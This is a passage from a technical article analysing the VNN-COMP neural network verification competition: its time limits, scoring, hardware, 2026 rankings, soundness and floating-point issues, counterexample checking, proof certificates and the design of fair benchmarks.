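| 90–116 s | cersyve 90, cifar100 100, tinyimagenet 100, vit 100, malbeware 100, sat_relu 100, nn4sys 111, ACAS Xu 116 | 1,242 |
| 150–210 s | soundnessbench 150, relusplitter 180, metaroom 209 | 280 |
| 300–360 s | dist_shift 300, yolo 300, collins_rul_cnn 348, challenging_certified_training 360 | 266 |
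| 480–600 s | traffic_signs 480, tllverifybench 600, ml4acopf 600 | 146 |
| 900–1,200 s | linearizenn 900, cgan 1,029, vggnet16 1,200 | 99 |

About 77% of the instances belong to benchmarks with an average limit below two minutes, and 3% to benchmarks that allow 15 minutes or more. Limits can also vary within a benchmark. In relusplitter, for example, the harder instances get three times as long as the originals they were built from.

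Two benchmarks exceed the stated six-hour cap. The time limits in linearizenn, which checks an aircraft-taxiing controller, add up to 15 hours, and those in ml4acopf, which concerns electricity grids, add up to 11.5 hours. Under the cap, the limits per instance could have averaged at most 360 seconds in linearizenn and 313 seconds in ml4acopf. Neither the rules nor the benchmark descriptions explain the exceptions. An older rule does not explain them either, because both benchmarks have 2024 in their names and the cap was already six hours that year.

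### Points and normalization

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. An undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 150 points. Suppose a tool has an answer that is correct with probability $p$. If the organizers can detect every error, reporting the answer raises the expected total only when

$$10p - 150(1 - p) > 0,$$

which means $p > 0.9375$. In 2022 the penalty was 100 points, so the threshold was about 91%. The organizers usually do not know the true answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

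The organizers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool reached on it, and multiply by 100. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size.

The effect is large because the benchmarks differ so much in size. The cersyve benchmark, about safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, and the best tools solved all of them, so each is worth 8.3 points of the final score. The best tools also solved all 1,080 instances of safeNLP, where each is worth 0.09 points, so one cersyve instance counts as much as 90 from safeNLP. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, lost 8.3 points for leaving one cersyve instance unsolved, but only 3.1 for leaving 33 unsolved on safeNLP.

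The penalty for a wrong answer is similarly uneven across benchmarks. On safeNLP, one wrong answer deducts 1.4 points. On cersyve, even 11 correct answers and one wrong one add up to $110 - 150 = -40$, which the organizers count as zero, so a single error leaves the verifier with no points for that benchmark.

A benchmark score of 100 does not mean that a tool solved everything. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on challenging_certified_training with 38 of 60 instances, because no other tool solved more. Scores also depend on who else enters. On vit, a set of vision transformers, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 instances, more than any other tool except Act, from the University of New South Wales. Act reported proofs for all 200, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5. (Whether to believe such answers is a matter for the next section.)

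### From a speed bonus to a plain cutoff

Speed used to earn points as well. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a bonus of 2 points for the fastest tool on each solved instance and 1 point for the second fastest. Times below one second counted as one second, and tools within 0.2 seconds of each other tied.

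The speed bonus could put a tool ahead of one that solved considerably more instances. On a benchmark of 100 instances, a tool that solved 84 and was the fastest on each would have scored 1,008 points, while a tool that solved all 100 but was never among the two fastest would have scored 1,000.

The organizers had dropped the bonus by 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and did not bring it back in 2025 or 2026. An answer after one second now earns as much as an answer just before the limit. The score therefore depends only on the number of instances each tool has solved at the cutoff, which is a single point on its curve in the previous section's cactus plots.

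On the first ACAS Xu instance, ten tools reported a proof and each received 10 points, though their published times ranged from 1 second for nnenum to 98 seconds for NNV. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, so its reported proofs are only probably correct. It took between 65 and 69 seconds on each of the first 45 instances. If the benchmark had contained 400 instances instead of 186, the cap would have reduced the limit to 54 seconds, and SobolBox, at the same speed, would have earned nothing on those 45.

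### Machines of equal cost

Each team chooses one of three Amazon Web Services machines. The first has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, the second has 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third has 8 virtual processors and an older V100 GPU with 16 GB. In 2022 each machine cost around three dollars an hour, so a method that cannot use a GPU gets more processors for about the same price. Comparing tools at similar prices is useful to someone who rents computers, but it does not show which algorithm would win on identical hardware. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the A10G machine, and nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple ran on the one without a GPU.

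Cost is also a plausible reason for the six-hour cap. The time limits in the 2026 regular track add up to 132 hours. If all 13 tools had timed out on every instance, one evaluation would have cost about $5,000 at the 2022 price, not counting test runs. Ladner and colleagues call the expense high, and the organizers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers.

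The organizers also correct for each tool's start-up delay. They run the tool on trivial networks and treat its shortest time as overhead. In 2022, the organizers subtracted this overhead from the measured times, as Müller and colleagues explain. Speed no longer earns points, so they now use the overhead only to adjust each tool's time limits.

In 2026, start-up overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for Act, with α,β-CROWN at 5.6. Without the correction, start-up would have used more than half of Act's 20-second limit per instance on safeNLP and over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's, but less than 1% of any tool's 1,200-second limit on vggnet16. The correction may still be too small for a tool that takes longer to load larger networks, because the organizers use the shortest start-up they observe.

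### Who chooses the benchmarks

The participating teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. Since 2024, a benchmark has entered the regular track if at least half of the teams voted for it, and an extended track if it got at least one vote. The extended track has its own ranking. The regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

Many of the people who propose benchmarks also enter tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and so had a part in setting their limits. The published scores allow a rough check of whether this decided the ranking:

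| Tool | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team | Other 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700.0 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 17 of the other benchmarks, so removing its team's proposals would not change the order of these four tools. The seven benchmarks do affect the distances. They make up less than a third of the track but account for about half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT. This could mean that the benchmarks suit α,β-CROWN, or simply that they are hard, since Vibecheck also did well on them.

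Organizers of VNN-COMP also compete in it. The competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak as general chairs and Konstantin Kaulen as one of the evaluation chairs. Johnson belongs to the teams behind NNV and its successor n2v, Bak belongs to those behind nnenum and Vibecheck, and Kaulen wrote SuperSimple. Outsiders can check the scoring, because the organizers publish the result files and the scripts that compute the scores.

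### The 2026 ranking

The table shows the first nine of the 13 tools in the regular track, which had 3,373 instances. The third column gives the number of benchmarks on which each tool solved at least one instance.

| Tool | Score | Benchmarks | Solved | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 24 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 24 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
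| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 24 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 22 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 19 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 13 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 11 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 20 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 16 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. The same two tools also led the extended track, with 600 and 574 points out of a possible 600.

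Further down the table, the number of benchmarks a tool can handle strongly affects its rank. Bright, from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV but finished two places lower. It averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks where it solved anything, while NNV averaged 60 on 19. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and a tool scores zero on a benchmark it cannot read, just as it does on one where it fails. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for someone with one small ReLU network to verify, and the results on individual benchmarks are more useful.

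The 65-point gap between the first two tools also depends on a few instances. On traffic_signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, 14 more than Vibecheck, which gave it a 38.9-point advantage. On soundnessbench, a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples, a single wrong answer lowered α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 83 and raised Vibecheck's from 90 to 100. Without that error, the overall gap would have been about 93 points.

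Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from a person's instructions. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slope optimization and MILP solving, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

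Vibecheck finished far ahead of nnenum, the Stony Brook group's older tool, which came eleventh. The organizers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, though they can only detect a false proof if someone has a counterexample. Its result shows that two people can now quickly build a verifier close to the state of the art with the help of an AI coding model. Most of the underlying methods had already appeared in papers, and some in open-source tools, so the result doesn't indicate how long they would take to invent. α,β-CROWN kept a clear lead on several of the harder benchmarks. It solved 38 instances of challenging_certified_training to Vibecheck's 33, and 123 vision-transformer instances to Vibecheck's 111.

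### What a tool without branching can solve

SuperSimple, a baseline that never splits a problem, offers a way to estimate how much of these results comes from search. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. Kaulen built it partly to show what a non-expert could achieve with modest equipment and partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

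This short procedure solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track. More than half of them came from safeNLP, and about two thirds were counterexamples. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved anything, the comparison with α,β-CROWN is:

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 1,007 | 1,087 |
| Proved | 544 | 1,607 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples but only 34% as many proofs. More than half of the missing counterexamples were on soundnessbench, whose designers hid them from attacks such as PGD. An attack is therefore enough to disprove most of the false properties in the competition, and branch and bound contributes mainly proofs.

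The difference in proofs overstates the effect of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. It proved nothing on cifar100, tinyimagenet or challenging_certified_training, which use larger image classifiers, and its slower hardware may be partly responsible. The designers of cifar100 and tinyimagenet had also removed most instances that CROWN could prove by itself.

Small networks allow a cleaner comparison because bounding them takes little computation on any machine. The safeNLP classifiers, for example, have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples on safeNLP but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties, and on ACAS Xu it proved 54 of 139. About 61% of the true properties on each benchmark needed more than a single round of bounds. A complete verifier usually handles these by splitting or by solving an exact MILP.

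On other benchmarks, search was almost unnecessary. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances of malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, and scored 99.3, so malbeware results are almost useless for judging how well a tool branches. SuperSimple also proved 53 of the 64 true properties in dist_shift, which concerns slanted digits.

### Changes from year to year

The next table lists the final places of six tools that took part in each of the last three competitions. The 2024 places are from Brix and colleagues, and the 2025 places from the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

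| Tool | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |

The six-hour cap, the points, the penalty and the choice of machines stayed the same between 2025 and 2026. The benchmarks and competitors changed, and the checking of counterexamples became stricter about numerical tolerance.

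A tool's rank can change without the tool getting better or worse. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so if those entries are correct, it fell from second to fourth with no change to the program. The two tools that moved ahead of it were Vibecheck, a new entrant, and PyRAT, which its developers had switched from the CPU machine in 2025 to the GPU machine in 2026. Some ranks in the middle of the table also depend on details of the rules. In 2025, an alternative scoring scheme that the organizers considered would have swapped NNV and nnenum.

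### Do short limits favour easy instances?

Liao and colleagues object that recent competitions have concentrated on instances that can be solved quickly. If they are right, the competitions reward verifiers that start fast, and developers have little reason to work on instances that need an hour.

The 2026 results partly support this. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Nine tools solved everything in linearizenn, and seven did so in collins_rul_cnn, which predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. These benchmarks still separate strong tools from weak ones, but they don't separate the leaders from each other. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 came from five benchmarks: vit, cifar100, cora, tinyimagenet and challenging_certified_training. The first four allow an average of 100 seconds or less.

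Longer limits might not settle many of those 190, since α,β-CROWN gained few proofs from extra time in Liao and colleagues' tests. A short limit is more likely to harm a method that starts slowly. For example, a 100-second limit would have cut off α,β-CROWN's optional MILP stage on the two small digit classifiers where it needed 240 seconds. A two-minute limit would probably also have hidden most of Hybrid MILP's advantage on the CIFAR-10 network where it averaged 417 seconds per image.

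Some benchmark designers defend short limits. The CORA team at the Technical University of Munich points out that verifying a single instance can take days, which is often hard to justify. Its benchmark encourages fast verification by allowing an average of 30 seconds per instance, and it includes networks trained to be easier to verify. A short limit makes more sense for a user with thousands of properties to check than for someone who has to verify an aircraft controller once.

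Other designers have tried to make the instances harder. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen argue that many existing instances are either too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. Their program, relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it has more unstable neurons but computes the same function. The resulting instances separated the mid-ranked verifiers, with NeuralSAT solving 108 of 120 and Bright 82, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120.

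Kaulen took a different approach in challenging_certified_training, choosing instances by their running time in the 1,000-second runs on six image classifiers from the previous section. For each network he chose two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out. The benchmark therefore includes 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve and 18 that had taken it between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The six-hour cap limits the effect of including the slower instances, because it allows an average of only 360 seconds for each of the 60 instances. A verifier that needs 600 seconds on one of them would get no credit for it, even though Kaulen already knew that the instance was solvable.

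The organizers have not announced longer limits, but Ladner and colleagues hope that a new, more expressive format for properties will encourage people to propose harder benchmarks. They also suggest scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year, less tuning of tools to individual benchmarks, and a batch mode in which a tool processes many instances together. This would remove most of the start-up problem. If each tool had one time budget for the whole batch, it could also use time saved on easy instances to work on hard ones, which separate limits do not allow.

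## How wrong answers distort a comparison

A bound that is too high can end a branch of the search early, so a bug that makes a verifier unsound can also make it fast. The two-neuron network of the earlier sections has margin $2.5 - p - q$, with a true minimum of 0.5. A correct backward pass uses both neurons' upper lines and gets a lower bound of $-0.5$, so the verifier has to search. A program that mistakenly used the lower lines, with slope 0, would get 2.5 and finish at the root, and its answer would happen to be right. If the constant in the margin were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the true minimum would be $-0.5$ and the property would be false, but the faulty program would still report a proof at the root.

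An unsound verifier can show more proofs and shorter times than its rivals in a results table. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, and that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No competitor had a counterexample to contradict them. The benchmark's designers had left out images that PGD could break, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

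In 2026, Act reported 200 proofs on the same benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But Act proved only 35 properties on cifar100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and 2 on cora, where α,β-CROWN proved 25. Act's 200 proofs may be correct, but given these results, such a large lead on transformers needs better support than the lack of a counterexample. Discarding Act's answers on this benchmark would not change any tool's overall place.

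### Real arithmetic and floating point

Even a program without bugs can be unsound, because the proofs behind CROWN and its successors hold for exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A neuron may sum hundreds of terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.

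Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function $x/(1 + |x|)$, which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as $x$ grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version can decrease. Raising $x$ from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

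Rounding affects the verifier's own calculations, so it may compute a lower bound of $10^{-9}$ when the true minimum is slightly below zero. Developers can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which takes extra work and loosens the bounds a little. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating point. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit arithmetic or in 64-bit, which is more precise but slower on most GPUs. Tools benefit from such care in the competition only if a less careful tool gives a wrong answer and someone detects it.

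The deployed network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analyses. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact network, and practically sound if it covers every output the deployed program can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even with careful rounding, because an interval computed for one order of additions may exclude the result of adding in a different order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, since the deployed network would still round.

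Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, on digit classifiers designed to behave differently once deployed. Every verifier declared some images robust that were not robust on the deployed network. Because a simulated attacker built these networks, the experiment does not suggest that published verification rates for ordinary networks are far off. It matters more to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source and relies on a proof of its safety. They do not offer a verifier that is sound in practice, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed precision and order of operations.

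Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered correctly on 11% of the programs and wrongly on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Exact-arithmetic verifiers have no practical replacement yet for networks of useful size.

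### Benchmarks with known answers

The competition's organizers normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, contain instances whose answers their designers know in advance.

SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, turns logical formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. It has 50 formulas that some true/false assignment satisfies and 50 that none does, with 2 to 100 variables each. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and two outputs. On inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the first output starts at 1 and loses 1 for every clause that the input leaves unsatisfied. The second output adds up

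$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

over all the variables. This expression is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between. An input violates the property if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so a violation exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Manino and colleagues generated formulas with known answers for a similar set of networks. For a satisfiable formula, they chose the solution first and then added random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they started from the contradiction "$x_1$ and not $x_1$" and repeatedly replaced a clause $C$ with the two clauses "$C$ or $y$" and "$C$ or not $y$", where $y$ is a new variable. Together these are equivalent to $C$, so the formula stays unsatisfiable as it grows.

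In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly. CORA gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, which cancelled its 65 correct ones and left it with a score of zero.

SoundnessBench instead hides counterexamples in trained networks. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data. For each network, they picked ten inputs, planted a violating point near the edge of the box around each one, and trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept the planted violations slight, because a large error is easier for an attack to find. They then discarded a planted point if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, could find any violation in its box. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. They also added ordinary instances so developers could not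 assume that every property was false.

In tests with a 100-second limit and neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. With input splitting, α,β-CROWN reported seven false proofs and NeuralSAT four. The errors came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that both tools use to compute bounds. Its code handled only pooling windows that lie exactly side by side, and returned wrong bounds for other layouts without warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Comparing these two tools with each other could not have exposed it, because both made the same mistake.

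The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect that the connection to an external solver caused them, but nobody has found the exact cause. PyRAT produced none, though it does not support the transformers.

No tool reported a false proof on plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This is reassuring about the core methods, although most of these runs ended undecided and so tested little. All the errors involved less common layers and activation functions, for which the code is newer and fewer competing tools can run.

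The competition uses its own version of SoundnessBench. Its 2025 description stated that every instance was false, so any proof was suspect. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN refuted another 45 and got the remaining one wrong, while NeuralSAT got eight wrong. The 45 refutations suggest that these counterexamples are no longer well hidden from the best tools. Ladner and colleagues say that the organizers will explore scoring tools directly against known answers.

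### Checking a counterexample

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. In November 2025, however, Wu (2025) told participants in a message to the competition's mailing list, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organizers therefore published two rankings. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when they ran it on their own machine. The second also accepted a counterexample that came within $10^{-6}$ of violating it. The table combines the two sets of results from Kaulen and colleagues.

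| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, $10^{-6}$ | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped places because 19 of NNV's proofs became errors, while nnenum's score hardly changed. With the tolerance, the organizers accepted more counterexamples from other tools, and any proof of a property with one of these counterexamples counted as wrong.

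Those proofs may have been correct. Suppose the lowest margin in the box is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Then $f > 0$ holds, and a sound verifier may prove it. Another verifier returns the input with that margin as a counterexample, because it is within $10^{-6}$ of a violation. The tolerance has changed the requirement from $f > 0$ to $f > 10^{-6}$, so both answers are defensible but concern different properties. An organizer who accepts both gives credit for contradictory answers, but penalizing the proof would penalize a correct result.

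For 2026 the organizers separated exact counterexamples from near ones. They now check each submission in four steps:

1. They take the input from the tool's file and ignore any output values written there.
2. They check that the input lies inside the allowed region, with no tolerance.
3. They run the network on it in a fixed software environment, on the CPU of the machine type that the team chose.
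4. They compare the output with the property. An exact violation earns full points, and any proof of that property then counts as wrong. A violation within $10^{-4}$ also earns full points but has no effect on other tools' proofs. Anything else counts as an incorrect answer.

On SAT ReLU, for example, an input of 0.999999 instead of 1 raises the second output to about 0.000001, so the input narrowly misses being an exact violation and falls into the near category.

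Two tools can therefore still both earn points for contradictory answers, but a near counterexample no longer leads to a penalty for a correct proof. The 2026 results contain at least one such contradiction. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and Vibecheck refuted 17 on a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances. The total is 51, so at least one property received both answers. Neither tool was penalized, probably because of the near category.

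The new rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but it cannot determine which answer is right in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, and that a different environment could classify the same input differently.

### What the 2026 error counts contain

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the 2026 regular track. The published count combines false proofs with refutations that lacked a valid counterexample.

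| Tool | Incorrect | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on soundnessbench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu |
| Act | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cgan |
| CORA | 1 | sat_relu |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | soundnessbench |

A false proof is much more serious for a user than a faulty counterexample file, but the error totals count both together. The errors of Agate, an early prototype, probably came from faulty files. It received no credit for any refutation, and it made 661 errors on safeNLP, which has 662 false properties. A tool that often reported false proofs would be unlikely to show this pattern.

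NeuralSAT's errors probably have a similar cause. It had proved all but 28 of the true properties on safeNLP, so at least 58 of its 86 errors there concerned false ones. In 2025, apparently with the same code, it had only five errors under zero tolerance, so the stricter check may have rejected counterexamples that earlier rules accepted.

These errors decided third place. Each one carried a 150-point penalty, so NeuralSAT scored zero on both safeNLP and soundnessbench. If it had left those 94 instances undecided, it would have scored about 89 and 51 on those benchmarks, and its total would have been roughly 1,866, ahead of PyRAT's 1,814.

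### Proofs that another program can check

A valid counterexample lets others confirm a refutation without trusting the verifier. Some verifiers can also produce evidence that lets others check a proof. According to *PICID* (2025), this evidence usually takes the form of a proof tree, which records the splits and, for each leaf, a list of weights called a proof vector. Multiplying the leaf's constraints by these weights and adding the results gives a contradiction. The tree also contains lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier derived from the behaviour of a ReLU.

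The two-neuron network has a short proof of this kind. A violation would need $p + q \ge 2.5$. Each neuron's input is at most 2, so two lemmas at the root state that $p \le 2$ and $q \le 2$. The tree then has three leaves:

- With the first neuron off, $p = 0$ and $p + q \le 2$.
- With the first on and the second off, $q = 0$ and again $p + q \le 2$.
- With both on, adding $p = x_1 + x_2$ and $q = x_1 - x_2$ with equal weights gives $p + q = 2x_1 \le 2$.

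A checker confirms the lemmas, repeats the additions, and makes sure that the splits cover every case. Its work doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the weights. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that users then have to trust only a small, simple checker instead of a large program optimized for speed. Marabou has a built-in checker like this, but it uses floating-point arithmetic and so could make rounding errors of its own. The paper recommends writing checkers in a functional programming language, which allows precise arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is sound.

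Proof size is a major problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that Marabou's proofs grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing them may take a lot of memory even for small networks. In the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN without clipping needed an average of about 52,000 subproblems per ACAS Xu proof, and about half of those would be leaves. Storing one 8-byte weight per neuron for each leaf would take roughly 60 megabytes, or roughly 20 gigabytes for a network with 100,000 ReLUs and the same number of leaves. A leaf can have several valid proof vectors, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes, so a tool may be able to choose a smaller proof.

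Checking also takes time, because the checker has to process every leaf even though it does no searching. If it runs on a CPU with exact arithmetic, it could take longer than the GPU search that produced the proof. A proof could instead record only the splits and let the checker solve a linear program at each leaf, which would shrink the file but make the checker slower and more complicated.

α,β-CROWN already computes much of what a certificate would need. Its bounds hold for any permitted slopes and multipliers, so a checker could in principle take the final values for each leaf and recompute the bound with careful rounding. It would also have to confirm the ranges of the hidden neurons.

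The organizers called mandatory proofs a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs, but existing methods are tied to particular verifiers, and requiring proofs now would probably exclude many entrants. The organizers would also have to agree on a common format and decide whether writing and checking a proof counts towards the time limit. That decision could change how many instances a tool solves on a benchmark with limits as short as safeNLP's.

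## How to design a fair comparison

A comparison between verifiers can mislead even if every answer in it is correct, because the choice of instances, hardware, settings or time limit can favour one tool. The right choices also depend on whether the comparison is meant to show a developer if a new branching rule helps or to show a user which verifier to run.

### Choosing the instances

Benchmark designers often remove easy instances because every tool solves them. Ladner and colleagues report that, for the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team randomly drew 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of two networks from those that neither a PGD attack nor a CROWN-like bound could settle.

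This filter concentrates the computing time on instances that need a search. But it uses one kind of verifier to decide which instances are easy. A tool with a different bounding method might have failed on some of the discarded images, and those failures no longer count against it. The benchmark also gives no credit for verifying such images quickly, although they may be most of what a user wants to verify.

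Choosing only instances that one tool failed to solve is even riskier. Suppose verifiers A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 instances, and 700 of these are the same. If the comparison keeps only the 200 instances that A failed to solve, A solves none of them and B solves half. Keeping only B's failures would reverse the result, although both tools solve the same number of instances in the full set.

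The challenging_certified_training benchmark has a mild form of this bias, because Kaulen chose its instances by α,β-CROWN's running times. Timeouts were 5% of the 60,000 original runs but are 30% of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN solves only a fifth of the instances in seconds, so the benchmark can include few that α,β-CROWN solves quickly and another tool solves slowly or not at all. This selection puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, which makes its first place there somewhat more impressive.

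A designer who samples from groups in this way can correct for it by publishing the size of each group. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ original instances, and a verifier solves $k_h$ of the $n_h$ sampled from it, an estimate of its rate on the full set is

$$\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

The estimate is useful only if each sample is large enough. On the standard CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 images, and the benchmark includes three of them. Each of the three represents about 219 images, so another verifier that proved one of them would gain 2.2 percentage points.

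A safer design is to draw instances at random from everything the comparison is meant to cover and run every verifier on all of them. If the easy instances make the results hard to read, researchers can set aside those that every verifier solved within a few seconds. This lowers every tool's count by the same number, so the differences between counts stay the same. Running the tools on easy instances adds little time. However, the remaining set depends on which tools took part, and a weak verifier can keep many easy instances in it. Researchers should therefore also report each tool's solve rate on the full sample.

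### Equal machines, equal cost or equal energy

The fairest way to compare two versions of the same verifier is to run them on the same machine. Davis and Wu tested α,β-CROWN with and without their lemmas, using 96 CPU cores and one A100 GPU for each benchmark, with a memory limit of 128 GB. Both versions had the same resources, so any difference comes from the lemmas. The absolute times are less useful to someone with a desktop computer.

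Running every verifier on the same machine is unfair when one needs a GPU and another needs many CPU cores. A machine with a fast GPU and eight cores favours the GPU-based verifier, while a 64-core machine without a GPU may prevent that verifier from running. The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP therefore offers different machines of roughly equal price.

König compared five CPU-based and three GPU-based verifiers, setting their time limits according to hardware prices. The CPU tools had 3,600 seconds on one core. On Amazon's price list, a machine comparable to that single core cost $0.0464 an hour, and one with a GPU cost $2.176, or 46.9 times as much. König therefore divided the time limit by 46.9 for the GPU tools, which gave them about 77 seconds.

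The cut had surprisingly little effect. On the ReLU networks, α,β-CROWN solved 4,075 of 5,000 instances with the full hour and only 11 fewer after the cut. BaDNB, a GPU verifier from the Oval group, solved 3,520 with the full hour and 132 fewer after the cut. Most GPU tools still solved more instances than the CPU tools, so the conclusion here does not depend much on the exact price ratio.

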